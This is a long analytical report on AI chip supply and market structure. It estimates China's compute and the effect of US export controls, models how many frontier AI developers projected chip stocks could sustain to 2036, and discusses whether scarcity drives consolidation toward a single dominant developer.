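This estimate comes from satellite images. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour over a cooling tower and blurred colours around moving fans suggested that some of the buildings were running. By August, three were running, with 170 megawatts between them.

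Cottier and Bye could not see the chips, so they assumed that each building held the mix Huawei had been selling four months before the building opened, mostly 910Cs. That gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% range for the whole site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Each megawatt at Horinger therefore powers about 480 H100e, compared with 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200s. China has plenty of electricity, but it needs two and a half times as much for the same computing speed.

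The 7% figure compares two sites, so it can't be used to estimate China's total compute. Horinger had used only 11% of the 910Cs sold, and 81,000 H100e is under 3% of ChinaTalk's total. Two other Chinese sites are probably as large or slightly larger. China has over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

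Horinger is also large enough for Chinese developers' current training runs. If its chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, they could perform the operations in DeepSeek's V4-Pro run in under three days. At half that utilisation, which may be more realistic for Huawei's software, the run would take five days. The chip shortage therefore probably isn't limiting developers' final training runs.

### American rules and Chinese approvals

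The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the rules, but the American government banned two of these, the A800 and H800, in 2023 and a third, the H20, in April 2025.

In January 2026, the US government loosened its rules on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. It now considers each application separately instead of normally refusing. Applicants must show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own users and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. A 25% tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

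IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that H200s for China can hardly meet the first condition, because they compete with American customers' chips for scarce wafers, memory or packaging. But the head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the bureau had approved over 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell, according to congressional records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

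Few of those chips have reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing is holding them back to reduce its reliance on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because so many chips would cost at least $15 billion, over six times the sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume.

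Renting chips is much less restricted than buying them. Chinese companies can generally rent chips located abroad unless they are on a sanctions list or want the chips for a forbidden purpose. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there is no limit on how much each customer can rent, even of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia can't sell to China.

### Seven developers, enough chips for two

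At the end of 2026, a competitive developer probably needs 0.7 to 2.3 million H100e, with 1.4 million as a middle value (a fifth of what OpenAI is likely to have). If Chinese companies have 5.8 million running and use half of them for frontier AI, which is slightly more than the share worldwide, the supply is enough for two developers:

5.8 million × 0.5 ÷ 1.4 million = 2.1

The range for what a developer needs gives between one and four. The next table keeps the middle value and changes the supply.

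| Case | Chinese compute (H100e) | Developers it could sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips only | 1.7 million | 0.6 |
| No renting abroad | 3.2 million | 1.1 |
| Current estimate | 5.8 million | 2.1 |
| Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 6.4 million | 2.3 |
| China receives all 3.4 million chips in the applications | 9.1 million | 3.3 |

A ban on renting would therefore matter more than anything Beijing decides about the chips in Hong Kong. Large-scale exports would matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

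China has at least seven serious developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. If they shared the 2.9 million H100e equally, each would have about 410,000, or 6% of OpenAI's likely total. Under the catch-up formula, a developer with that share would be almost nine months behind if methods improve tenfold a year, slightly more than the five-to-eight-month lag typical of open-weight models. So all seven can keep releasing good models, but most have too little compute to match the leaders for long.

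Chinese developers are also short of money. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about $9 billion a year from AI, estimated as a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's in February. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would rent fewer than 700,000 H100e for a year, half of what one competitive developer needs. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can also use profits from shopping, advertising and games, but the other four depend on investors. Even DeepSeek's reported $7 billion would rent only about 530,000 H100e for a year.

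This supply could sustain two or three well-supplied developers if someone concentrated the chips. Beijing has pushed companies to buy Chinese chips, and TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that these will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026. It is unclear whether Beijing also steers chips to a few chosen developers. The H200s that reached China were spread out, with several large internet companies receiving about 10,000 each. The American licences were also spread out, in blocks of up to 75,000 chips, and some went to companies that are not frontier developers, such as the carmaker BYD and the taxi company DiDi.

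Market competition may concentrate chips in a few companies without any order from Beijing. China's largest hyperscaler already leases a fifth of the country's data centre capacity, and companies that profit from other businesses can outbid independent developers. Beijing could speed this up because it decides which companies may import chips.

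## How many frontier developers would projected supply sustain to 2036?

The division that gave China enough chips for two developers also works for the whole world. If S is the compute stock, f the share of it that frontier developers can obtain and R the compute each of them needs, the number of developers the stock can sustain is

N = f × S ÷ R

At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents (H100e) were running, and OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them. If frontier developers could have obtained 80% of the stock, a far larger share than the five leading American developers had, N would have been 0.8 × 16 ÷ 1.7, or about 7.5, which is enough chips for seven developers the size of OpenAI. Across Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's compute, N would be between 5.9 and 10.2.

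### If every developer kept quadrupling

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If both rates continued and every frontier developer had to keep up with OpenAI, N would fall by a quarter each year. The second row of the table uses the stock's slower growth in the latest year and assumes that developers' needs only triple.

| Yearly growth | N at the end of 2025 | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
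|---|---|---|---|---|
| S triples, R quadruples | 7.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| S grows 2.6 times, R triples | 7.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Small differences in the growth rates have a large effect on the number of developers. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. If R quadruples every year, capacity growing at that rate would sustain 2.9 developers after five years, but capacity growing 2.6 times a year would sustain only 0.9.

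The same calculation applies to Epoch AI's example of two developers whose combined share of the stock grows from 20% to about 80% in five years. Each starts with 10%, so 80% of the stock could sustain eight developers of that size. If each developer's compute quadruples every year while the stock triples, each has 42% after five years, and 80% of the stock could sustain 1.9 developers of that size. The spare compute runs out sooner if more developers grow this fast. The five American developers had about 38% of the stock at the end of 2025 and would reach 80% in 2.6 years at the same growth rates.

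### Why this is a warning and not a forecast

The 0.4 in the first row can't happen, because each developer would need more chips than all of them together can obtain. The leaders' growth would have to slow to roughly the growth of the chip stock long before that.

The leading developers could avoid slower growth in their compute only if the whole industry grew faster. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders use most of the world's compute, quadrupling it every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even as chips deliver more computing speed per dollar. If speed per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, spending would eventually have to triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8% of today's world output. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Otherwise the leaders'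 compute will grow more slowly, though even flat spending would keep adding to the stock of compute for years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic about the largest training runs. It concludes that, if investment continues, limits on chip production are unlikely to stop these runs from growing at current rates before 2030. On current trends, the largest run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training did, and chip production could support a run using 100,000 times as much. But one reason the report gives for continued growth is that a large company can take a bigger share of the world's chips. A supply that keeps one developer on trend may therefore leave too little for its rivals.

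If the leading developer's compute grows more slowly, its rivals don't need to grow theirs as fast to keep up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more training compute, with only modest contributions from shared algorithmic progress or any one developer's special techniques. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to roughly match its rivals' compute growth, whether fourfold or 1.5-fold a year. The study covers only a few tests and leaves out reasoning models, so it is weaker evidence about 2026 models.

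### Measuring rivals against the leader

A better formula therefore sets each rival's needs as a fraction of the leader's compute. Let s be the leader's share of the stock and r the fraction of the leader's compute that a rival needs. Once the leader has its share, f − s is left for the rivals, and each of them needs r × s. Counting the leader too,

N = 1 + (f − s) ÷ (r × s)

Suppose frontier developers can obtain 80% of the stock, the leader has 25%, and a rival needs 0.3 times as much as the leader. The rivals then divide 55% of the stock into portions of 7.5%, which is enough for seven rivals, so N is about 8 including the leader. If the leader has 40% and a rival needs half as much, the rivals divide the remaining 40% that developers can obtain into portions of 20%, which is enough for two, so N is 3.

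This formula doesn't include the size of the stock, S, so doubling the world's chips doesn't make room for another developer if the leader also doubles its compute. Supply matters because the leader has its own plans for how much compute to use, and the more slowly the stock grows, the larger the share that planned compute takes up.

Estimates of the leading developer's share of the world's AI chips vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts a single AI company's share at 10–40%. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the two or three largest developers to have 15–20% each by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025 and will have about 17% a year later if its compute quadruples in 2026, so it may reach Dean's range a year early. Dean also projected a world stock of 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, but chip makers are on course to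 have sold about 53 million by then.

The result also depends on whether r is the smallest share of the leader's compute that a rival needs or the share that rivals actually have. If a fifth is enough, the chips that the five American developers had at the end of 2025 could have supported 13. There were only five because the four behind OpenAI averaged 63% of its compute and few other companies had the money and staff to compete. Setting r to the minimum gives the largest number of developers the chips could support, while setting it to about 60% gives the number they could support if rivals keep their current share.

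### A compute bill of $1.1 trillion

Developers could run out of money before they run out of chips. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute bill at close to $40 billion a year. If that bill tripled every year, it would reach $360 billion in two years and about $1.1 trillion in three.

We compare a developer's annual compute bill with the cost of renting all the world's AI chips for a year. The industry's capital spending isn't directly comparable, because it buys equipment that lasts several years, while the bill covers one year's use. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, roughly what OpenAI pays, renting the 42 million H100e likely to be running at the end of 2026 would cost about $550 billion a year. One developer's bill would be twice that by late 2029.

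Forecasts of the whole market in 2030 are not much larger than this $1.1 trillion bill. S&P Global (2026) expects AI infrastructure to bring in about $1.2 trillion, made up of $532 billion from inference, $336 billion from training and fine-tuning, and $295 billion from preparing data. Futurum Group's *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026) also forecasts $1.2 trillion for 2030, but its figure is for purchases of data centre chips and excludes buildings and electricity. Analysts have repeatedly underestimated AI spending, but even if the market were twice as large as S&P Global expects, the bill would take nearly half of it.

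Revenue would have to grow just as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. It notes that even doubling revenue in a year is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue. A developer with a $1.1 trillion compute bill would need about $1.6 trillion in revenue to break even, over three times Alphabet's current revenue.

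### Three scenarios

The scenarios use the following inputs.

| Input | Value | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute running at the end of 2026 | 42 million H100e worldwide, 7 million at the leader | Chip use |
| Growth in packaging capacity to 2030 | 20–45% a year | Wafers and packaging |
| Growth in HBM supply to 2030 | 22–51% a year | Memory |
| Fall in the price of computing speed | 26% a year | Cost |
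| Revenue needed to break even | 1.5 times the compute bill | Payers |
| Least compute a rival needs | A fifth of the leader's (range: a tenth to a third) | Fewer chips |
| Compute available to Chinese developers | 5.8 million H100e | China |

Chinese developers get their chips under different rules, so the scenarios leave out the 5.8 million H100e they own or rent. That leaves 36 million H100e at the end of 2026, up from about 13 million a year earlier. If OpenAI has 7 million, its share of this smaller pool is 19%. Subtracting only the China category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would count some chips twice, because that category excludes smuggled chips.

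The growth rates in the next table are judgements. The last row shows what the world's new chips and data centres would cost in 2030. This cost is based on an assumed price of $38 billion per gigawatt today, or about $31,000 per H100e, falling 26% a year.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in new chips (in H100e), 2026–2030 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| Yearly growth in new chips (in H100e), 2030–2036 | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
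| Leader's growth until 2031 | 15% a year faster than the stock | 8% a year faster | Same as the stock |
| Capital spending needed in 2030 | $1.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

The middle case assumes that output grows 1.6-fold a year, though factories could support faster growth. If packaging capacity and memory supply grow by about 35% a year and the same capacity yields 35% more computing speed each year, output would grow 1.8-fold a year. But buyers would then have to spend $3.4 trillion in 2030, so the middle case assumes that limited spending slows growth. Dean expected wafer limits to slow the growth in chip production to about 25% a year after 2027. With chips improving by 35% a year, output would grow 1.7-fold a year, close to the middle case.

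The slow case could easily happen, since it needs only about as much spending in 2030 as analysts now expect from the five hyperscalers alone. Matsuoka estimates that announced plans would expand installed capacity only about 2.6-fold by 2029, and he gives a 25% probability to a crash in which AI models become cheap commodities. In the fast case, spending in 2030 would equal well over 3% of today's world output, and further growth would make sense only if AI had made the economy much larger.

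All three cases assume that chips run for six years and that frontier developers obtain 70% of the stock outside China. Their share will probably be about 55% at the end of 2026, if OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute and the other three developers' compute grows at the same rate as the stock.

In the scenarios, the minimum compute a rival needs to stay within six months of the leader rises from 20% of the leader's in 2028 to 25% in 2031 and 30% in 2036. As growth slows, the leader adds less compute in six months, so a rival needs a larger share to stay that close. By the catch-up formula, a rival needs 14–26% of the leader's compute when everyone's compute grows fivefold a year, but 27–49% when it grows 1.4-fold. The scenarios include only part of this rise because customers may accept a longer delay when models improve slowly.

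| Scenario and date (end of year) | Stock outside China (H100e) | Leader's share | Most developers that fit | Developers if rivals average 60% of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 2028 | 113 million | 26% | 9 | 3 |
| Slow, 2031 | 362 million | 39% | 4 | 2 |
| Slow, 2036 | 1.2 billion | 39% | 3 | 2 |
| Middle, 2028 | 132 million | 23% | 11 | 4 |
| Middle, 2031 | 575 million | 29% | 6 | 3 |
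| Middle, 2036 | 3.4 billion | 29% | 5 | 3 |
| Fast, 2028 | 163 million | 19% | 14 | 5 |
| Fast, 2031 | 1.1 billion | 19% | 11 | 5 |
| Fast, 2036 | 9.3 billion | 19% | 9 | 5 |

The counts are rounded down because a developer with only part of the necessary compute can't compete. At the end of 2028, the leader has 29–31 million H100e in every scenario, but the amount left for everyone else is about 84 million in the slow case and 132 million in the fast one.

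In the middle case, the chip stock grows sixfold between 2031 and 2036 but sustains no additional developers, because the leader's compute grows with it. If the minimum compute for a frontier developer stayed at a fifth of the leader's, the stock could sustain eight developers in 2036 instead of five.

The higher counts are hard to reach because even the smallest rivals would be very expensive to run. In the middle case, the leader has about 167 million H100e in 2031. If the rental price of an H100e falls 26% a year from $1.50 an hour, the leader's compute costs about $490 billion a year. A rival with a quarter of that compute pays about $120 billion a year and needs $180 billion in revenue to break even, or a parent company willing to cover the loss. All frontier developers together would need about $1.8 trillion in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic now have about $110 billion between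 them, so AI revenue would have to grow roughly 75% a year until 2031. Both companies are growing much faster than that now, but few companies of any size have sustained that rate for five years.

Limited electricity could also bring the middle case closer to the slow one. If its chips were as efficient as Nvidia's Blackwells, the middle case's stock at the end of 2030 would need about 310 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected the world's AI data centres to reach around 100 gigawatts by then. That would be enough only if the average chip in 2030 were three times as efficient as a Blackwell.

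### China's separate pool

By the end of 2028, Chinese developers might have about 17 million H100e. This assumes Huawei makes nearly 2 million H100e in 2027 and 2028 together, smuggling continues at its recent rate, and the number of chips Chinese companies rent abroad grows with the stock there. Rented chips would make up almost 10 million of the 17 million. If half of the total goes to frontier AI and a competitive developer needs a fifth of the leader's 30 million H100e, this supply could sustain 1.4 developers. Without the rented chips, it could sustain 0.6.

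After 2028, much depends on whether Chinese memory makers can expand as planned. If Chinese compute stays at about 15% of the stock elsewhere, it would sustain 1.0 Chinese developer in 2031 and 0.9 in 2036 in the middle case. In 2036 it would sustain 1.3 in the fast case but only 0.6 in the slow case, because the leading foreign developer would be so large compared with the total supply.

China could raise these numbers by giving frontier AI more than half of its chips. At 80%, its supply would sustain 1.6 developers in 2031 in the middle case. Dean similarly expected China to keep around 12% of the world's compute but combine it in a single national effort. China would therefore probably add one developer to the numbers in the table, or two if supply grows fast.

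### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case in 2031, where the formula gives 6.7 before rounding, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the middle case, 2031 | Values tested | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share frontier developers can obtain (f) | 70% | 50% to 80% | 3.9 to 8.0 |
| Least compute a rival needs (r) | 25% of the leader's | 45% to 10% | 4.1 to 15 |
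| Leader's share (s) | 29% | 40% to 10% | 4.0 to 25 |
| Stock, with every share unchanged | 575 million H100e | Half to double | 6.7 |
| Stock, with the leader's compute unchanged | 575 million H100e | Half to double | 1.8 to 16 |

The leader's share has the largest effect on N because a larger share leaves less for rivals and raises the amount each rival needs to compete. But OpenAI's share has probably passed 10% already, and if the leader's share stays between 20% and 40%, N ranges only from 11 to 4. Within that range, the most important uncertainty is the minimum a rival needs, which is also the input with the weakest evidence.

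The last two rows show why people can disagree about whether chip supply matters. If every developer scales its plans with supply, halving the stock doesn't change how many developers it can sustain. If long-term contracts guarantee the leader its chips, halving the stock leaves room for only one developer. In a real shortage, the leader would probably lose some chips too, but a smaller share than its rivals would.

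### A halt in Taiwan

Nearly all AI chips outside China depend on TSMC, so an earthquake, a blockade or a war in Taiwan could stop most new supply at once. In the middle case, the stock grows from 73 million H100e at the end of 2027 to 226 million at the end of 2029. If such a halt cut new chips outside China by 90% in 2028 and 2029, the stock would reach only 88 million.

Existing chips would keep working, so no developer would lose its place immediately. If the leader also stopped growing, its share would fall slightly, and the formula would leave room for as many developers as before. But if the leader still tried to reach the 55 million H100e it would have had at the end of 2029 without the halt, it would need 63% of the chips outside China, which would leave no room for a competitive rival.

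The outcome would depend largely on who controlled the chips already installed. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of them. When SpaceX's contract to rent chips to Anthropic ends, it could take them back or charge much more for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have long contracts for much of what they use, but a contract for chips that TSMC hasn't made yet would help little. A newcomer could hardly get in without buying a company that already had chips.

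A longer halt would do more damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, a little longer than CNAS estimates, and TSMC's customers would need about five years to switch to another supplier. If the 90% cut lasted until the end of 2032, chips installed before 2027 would have reached the end of their six-year lives, and the stock would be about 118 million H100e instead of roughly 850 million. Developers would have to compete mainly on better methods, and a rival would need a larger fraction of the leader's compute to stay within six months.

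Chinese chip makers would become much more important, because SMIC's factories are on the mainland. Their 2028 output, about 1.3 million H100e, would rise from 2% to 22% of the new supply elsewhere. Chinese developers might not benefit overall, because they rent many TSMC-made chips abroad and would probably lose access to them if a conflict had caused the halt.

### Why forecasts of model numbers keep rising

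Forecasts that count AI models suggest a much more crowded field. Epoch AI's central projection was that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 at the start of 2026 to over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of such compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. For 2020 to 2023, the method's ranges included the actual number of models every time, but this was a fairly easy test because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to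 data from the same years.

These counts rise because the threshold stays fixed while compute gets cheaper and the largest runs grow. When both forecasts count only models near the largest run, most of the growth disappears. Kumar and Manning expect 14–16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with hardly any change between 2025 and 2028. Epoch AI's central projection is 11 in 2030. The range is from 3, if only one or two developers keep investing at that level, to 56, if AI becomes very profitable and investment spreads widely.

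If each frontier developer completes two or three large training runs a year, even 15 models a year would come from only five to eight developers, which is roughly what the scenarios allow when rivals are small. Epoch AI recommended forecasting the number of developers as a next step, because model counts are a poor guide to how competitive the industry will be.

Kumar and Manning include a simple limit on the number of developers. If the largest run takes half of all the compute spent on training in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can. The relative formula reduces to this limit, N = 1 ÷ s, when every rival has to match the leader (r = 1) and frontier developers can obtain all of that compute (f = 1). Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers.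 Of these, only xAI, now SpaceXAI, was near the top of the 2026 rankings.

Counting every model also makes the industry look less concentrated than it is. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, uses a sample of 164 models released in 2025 that it classes as frontier, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. It calculates a concentration index of about 490 for their developers. This is the sum of the squares of the developers' percentage shares, and twenty equal developers would have about the same index. But the index doesn't account for how much compute each developer's model used.

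Many companies will soon be able to afford a training run that passes a fixed compute threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $94 million in 2026 with 8-bit arithmetic, and would cost about $30 million in 2030 if prices fall 25% a year. By then it would be about 1/600 the size of the frontier run that Matsuoka projects.

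## Does scarcity lead to mergers or a single dominant developer?

Even if the world has enough chips for five or ten frontier developers, fewer may survive, because one large developer can do the same work more cheaply than several small ones. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when a single company can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. A model is expensive to train but cheap to use, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users rises. The same model can also write code, translate and answer medical questions, so one developer can serve all these uses more cheaply than several specialised ones.

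When they wrote that, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later the lead had mostly gone. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 labs whose models had passed the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI's newest model had only a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked developer's. They still warned that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as the necessary investment rises. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than the investment.

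### What two developers pay for twice

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much less one developer could spend on compute than two. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, $2.4 billion of it to serve customers and $6.5 billion for research and other work. Two developers of that size would spend $17.8 billion. One developer serving both sets of customers could do the research once and spend $11.3 billion, or 37% less. In a chip shortage, it could also use the spare research chips to serve more users.

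The saving lasts only if the combined developer doesn't put the money back into research, and with strong rivals it probably would. It also applies only to research, because serving twice as many users still takes about twice as many chips. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare serving users to making ping pong balls in a factory. Once the factory is full, a second company may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first company can.

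Goldstein and Salib also argue that the fixed costs are small compared with the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion cost for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $10 billion. This part of their argument is weak because the $1 billion covers only the final training run. OpenAI's R&D compute will cost about $25 billion in 2026, well over half of its annualised revenue in August.

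*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND, sets out criteria for a natural monopoly, including economies of scale and scope, similar products, sunk costs and network effects. AI clearly has economies of scale and scope. Its network effects are weak, since ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to one person when another joins. Data from users could help a popular developer improve its models, but Goldstein and Salib point out that progress now depends more on reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments.

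Sunk costs are those a company can't recover when it leaves the market. They are lower in AI than the size of the investment suggests, because a developer that leaves can rent out its chips, possibly at a profit during a shortage.

### A growing market with room for four

The economist John Sutton studied how many companies a market can support when each has to pay a large fixed cost. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give his formula for the simplest case:

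N = √(S ÷ F)

N is the number of companies, S is the market's yearly revenue, and F is each company's yearly fixed cost. The formula assumes that customers spend the same total whatever the price, and that companies compete by choosing how much to produce. The second assumption suits AI fairly well during a chip shortage, when a developer's capacity limits its sales.

If N equal companies split total revenue S, each takes in S ÷ N. More competitors mean thinner margins, and under these assumptions each company keeps 1/N of its revenue after production costs. That leaves S ÷ N² to pay its fixed cost, F. New companies enter until that amount just covers F, which gives the formula N = √(S ÷ F).

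A $200 billion market can support four developers if each has a fixed research cost of $12.5 billion. Each takes in $50 billion and keeps a quarter of it, which exactly covers that cost. The table shows what happens when the market, the fixed cost or both grow tenfold.

| Yearly market | Fixed cost per developer | N |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $12.5 billion | 4.0 |
| $2 trillion | $12.5 billion | 12.6 |
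| $2 trillion | $125 billion | 4.0 |
| $200 billion | $125 billion | 1.3 |

In some industries, technology determines the fixed cost, for example through the size of the smallest efficient plant, so a larger market has room for more companies. In other industries, companies choose how much to spend on research or advertising to win customers from each other. A larger market gives every company a reason to spend more on quality, because one percentage point of market share is worth $2 billion in a $200 billion market and $20 billion in a $2 trillion one. The fixed cost then rises with the market, so there is no more room for newcomers than before.

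In Ford and Stern's simulation of such a market, the number of companies rises to about three as the market grows, then slowly falls. Prices go up, but quality rises faster, so customers still gain. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) tested the theory on data from real industries and found support for most of it. In particular, market growth reduced concentration less where companies competed through research and advertising.

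AI looks like this second kind of industry. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, by the blogger tmychow, found that models stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models, for an average of only about six weeks and a median of three. These figures date from around spring 2025 and cover mainly software developers, who switch more readily than most users. They suggest that an AI developer that stops investing in quality can lose such customers within months.

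*The Warring States Period* cites an estimate that the whole AI industry's annualised revenue was $175 billion in mid-2026. With a fixed cost of $25 billion per developer, about what OpenAI spends on R&D compute, the formula gives 2.6 developers. The United States alone had five, because investors and parent companies were funding their losses in the hope of a larger market. Five developers could all cover their costs in a market of $625 billion if their research budgets stayed the same, but they would need $1.25 trillion if those budgets doubled as the market grew.

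### Why a shortage can keep weak developers alive

The number of survivors also depends on how hard developers compete on price. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the leading models are so similar and so easy to switch between that competition will eventually push prices down to the cost of running them. Developers would then earn almost nothing to cover their research costs. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that, at a 5% profit margin, recovering $4–8 trillion of AI investment in five years would take $16–32 trillion in revenue a year.

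Narayanan and Kapur think the frontier will stay competitive, although their argument, taken literally, leaves room for only one developer, since two equal ones would both lose their research money. They expect developers to earn their profits from products built on the models, such as coding tools and AI workers that know a company's procedures. Customers would find these much harder to replace than a model.

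Prices are still far above running costs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on compute to serve customers. The chip shortage helps explain this, because a developer with no spare capacity gains little by undercutting its rivals. A shortage can therefore keep some weaker developers in business. Price wars, and the failures that follow them, become more likely once chips are plentiful.

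### Who gets the scarce chips

Securing chips in a shortage takes more than money. Developers that book years ahead get theirs first, and suppliers prefer customers who look certain to pay. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's scramble for capacity after unexpected demand for its coding and office tools. Fewer suppliers would have been willing to build for a developer that was growing more slowly.

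Prepayment works in a similar way further up the supply chain, where customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines. A start-up can rarely pay for equipment that won't produce chips for two years.

Large companies can also design their own chips. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* found that only the largest technology companies use their own designs for AI, because the upfront costs are high. A company with its own design doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate it chips, but it still needs wafers and packaging from TSMC. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technology.

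TSMC favours long-standing customers when it allocates capacity. Nvidia, which had over 80% of the AI GPU market according to the OECD, also has to decide which customers to serve first. According to Korinek and Vipra, the US Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about how Nvidia made those decisions.

All of this favours companies that are already large. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that a company with its own cloud can reserve scarce processors for itself, spread their cost over many services and build its model into software that customers already use.

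Chip makers have good reasons to keep several developers in business. Nvidia earns gross margins of over 70%, and a single dominant developer could negotiate lower prices or switch to its own chips. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and other developers, and ASML has taken a stake in Mistral. Cloud companies spread their risk too. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic while developing their own models, so they earn something even if their own models fall behind.

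Suppliers don't help every developer, and a developer can press its investors not to fund competitors. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI insisted that the investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals.

### How one developer could win

Better models attract customers, whose payments buy more chips, which produce better models. This loop can drive out a rival only if the revenue gap becomes very large. If a rival needs a fifth of the leader's compute and both spend the same share of revenue on it, the leader has to earn five times as much to drive the rival out. Anthropic's revenue ran at an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI in August, a ratio of at most 1.7. Developers with wealthy parent companies can also keep competing with hardly any AI revenue.

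Habit could help a leading developer keep ordinary users. People tend to choose one search engine and stick with it, and tmychow notes that only Yahoo and Google have ever dominated web search. ChatGPT might benefit from the same habit. Business customers are harder to keep, partly because they can use tools that send requests to whichever developer's model they prefer.

AI speeding up its own development, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, is a more serious threat to competition. If a leader three months ahead progressed 10% faster than its rivals, its lead would grow by 1.2 months a year and double to six months in two and a half years. If it progressed 50% faster, its lead would double in half a year.

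Rivals would be using AI in their own research too, so the leader's advantage keeps growing only if its head start speeds up its research more than copying its methods speeds up theirs. Korinek and Vipra add that progress must not become difficult too quickly. *The Warring States Period* predicts that money and talent will gather around the first lab that shows convincing signs of such a loop, which would strengthen the loop further. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden breakaway of this kind highly implausible. Research agents have become much more capable in 2026, so the possibility deserves more weight than they give it, but no developer has pulled away so far.

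### Why the lead keeps changing

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 despite starting the year with less compute. Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the world's best model in the two or three years before they wrote: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They add that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the Transformer and had far more money and computers than any start-up.

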